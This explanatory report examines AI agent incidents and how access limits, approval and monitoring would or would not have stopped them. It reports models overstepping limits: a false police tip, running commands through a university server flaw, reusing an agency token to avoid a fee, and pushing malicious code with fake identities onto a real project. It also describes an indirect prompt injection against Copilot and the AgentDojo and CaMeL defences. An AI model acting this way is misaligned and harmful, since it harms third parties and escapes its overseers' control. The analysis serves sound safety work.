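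A ban on crime websites would have prevented this tip, but somebody would have had to anticipate the need for it, and for similar bans on every other kind of site where a false entry matters. Blocking all form submissions would have been more reliable, but it would also have ruled out many harmless test tasks, since even a library's search box is a form. Using saved copies of the pages would have let Claude fill in anything without consequences, though the test would have been somewhat less realistic.

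Most of the other cases fit what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5, working on a researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind the dashboard without paying the fee.

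A list of approved websites might not have prevented either case, because the university's server and the agency's dashboard could well have been on it. An effective limit would have had to allow ordinary use of a site but block the agent from running commands on its server or reusing its tokens. Human approval would have worked only if the reviewer could tell from a line of code which of these the agent was about to do.

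Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. It also built new tools, and Bot Mutiny reports that they blocked all the described cases when the company tested them. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how many new kinds of misbehaviour the tools would miss. It also doesn't show how much legitimate work they would interrupt.

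### A cyber test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in the same month. In a security challenge, it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code.

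AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs with seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

All seven models had much the same task and open internet access, so the choice of model probably mattered as well as the access. But 9 in 43 isn't a reliable failure rate for Mythos 5. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the challenge, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

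Mythos 5 attacked the software project to solve the challenge. In September 2026, Anthropic similarly observed that in earlier security tests where Claude had taken harmful actions, the models pursued only the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. A subject limit would therefore have found no off-topic behaviour to block. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI likewise found no clear sign of it outside testing.

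AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. Later experiments give reason to doubt that a written rule would have helped. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results.

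Network limits would have been more dependable. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the lack of any network restriction the most surprising part of the incident. His surprise was reasonable, because AISI already used fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. Limiting access to approved download sites would still have let agents fetch tools, but it would have made the test less like a real attack, in which the attacker can go anywhere. AISI left the connection open to preserve that realism.

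The project's maintainer, who was not at AISI, stopped the malicious code by refusing to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Other people can also redirect an agent from its task by planting instructions in text that it reads, even if the user does nothing wrong. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it may treat a sentence in a document as a command.

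Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make it send private data to an outsider. The employee who received the email did not have to click anything in it, but Copilot retrieved the text only when the employee used the assistant. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

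Reading email is within the product's domain, so a stricter subject limit would not have removed the flaw. The attack needed access to text written by outsiders, access to private files and a way to send data out of the company. Removing any one of these would have stopped the attack. The assistant would lose much of its value without outside emails or private files, so blocking outgoing data usually reduces its usefulness least. Asking employees to approve every transfer would help only if they could see what was leaving and where it was going.

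A parcel bot that reads customers' messages has the same weakness in principle. If it can look up only the parcel that the customer has proved is theirs, an attacker who plants an instruction can steal little information.

### What access limits achieve and cost

None of these companies published failure rates with and without an access limit. Kumar and colleagues left safeguard performance out of their statistics because their sources covered it too poorly. Their registry does give shares of harm by autonomy, but those can't show how an access limit changes the failure rate.

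*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against planted instructions in simulated workplaces with email, banking and travel tools. In one defence, the model picks the tools that a task needs before it reads any outside text, and the software removes the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from about 58% to about 7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The defence doesn't help when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. It also fails when an agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

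*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a stricter system called CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks uses that the deployer's rules forbid. Agents solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point drop is a small loss for an assistant with access to private files, but it might be too much for one that only recommends restaurants.

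Both studies concern attackers, but nobody attacked Replit's agent or the Claude model that wrote to the police. There is less evidence about failures of that kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated review of recent internal evaluations. Where the company had used its sandbox tools, which isolate a model from other systems, the review found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it was not supposed to reach. Models did exploit configuration mistakes, but they did not compromise any outside system. This is some evidence that containment helps, though an automated review can miss cases and this one did not measure how much containment helps.

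The cost of human approval is easier to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, and that a reviewer spends a minute on each request and catches 90% of the harmful ones. Reviewing everything takes almost 17 hours and lets through an average of 0.5 harmful actions a day. If 40 of the actions are irreversible and these include four of the five harmful ones, reviewing only those takes 40 minutes and lets through

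1 + (4 × 0.1) = 1.4

harmful actions a day, one of which somebody can undo. The comparison probably flatters the full review, because a person who approves hundreds of routine requests is likely to start approving them without reading.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

The time before anyone noticed ranged from almost none to more than two months.

| Case | Who noticed | Time before discovery |
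|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | The customer | Apparently a day at most |
| Project Vend's losses | Staff who were following the experiment | Mostly as they happened |
| Copilot flaw | Outside researchers looking for weaknesses | Unknown |
| False police tip | Anthropic, in an internal review | 72 days |
| UK cyber test | AISI's security team | Up to three days |

The fake police tip was easier to overlook than a missing database because it looked like spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department's system had flagged the tip and never passed it on for vetting. The police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on October 7, nine days after the company found it, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says it contacted them on October 8.

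AISI's staff noticed the attack because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. This set off a general security alarm, not one designed to watch the test. The staff stopped every run within an hour of looking into it. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the attack might well have continued for longer. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test.

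A courier company with an address-correcting agent is unlikely to have a security team like AISI's. It can still have the database record every change the agent makes and raise an alarm at the first deletion, since correcting an address never requires one. This check is simple because the task is narrow. A general assistant may have good reasons to delete things, so the same alarm would go off all the time.
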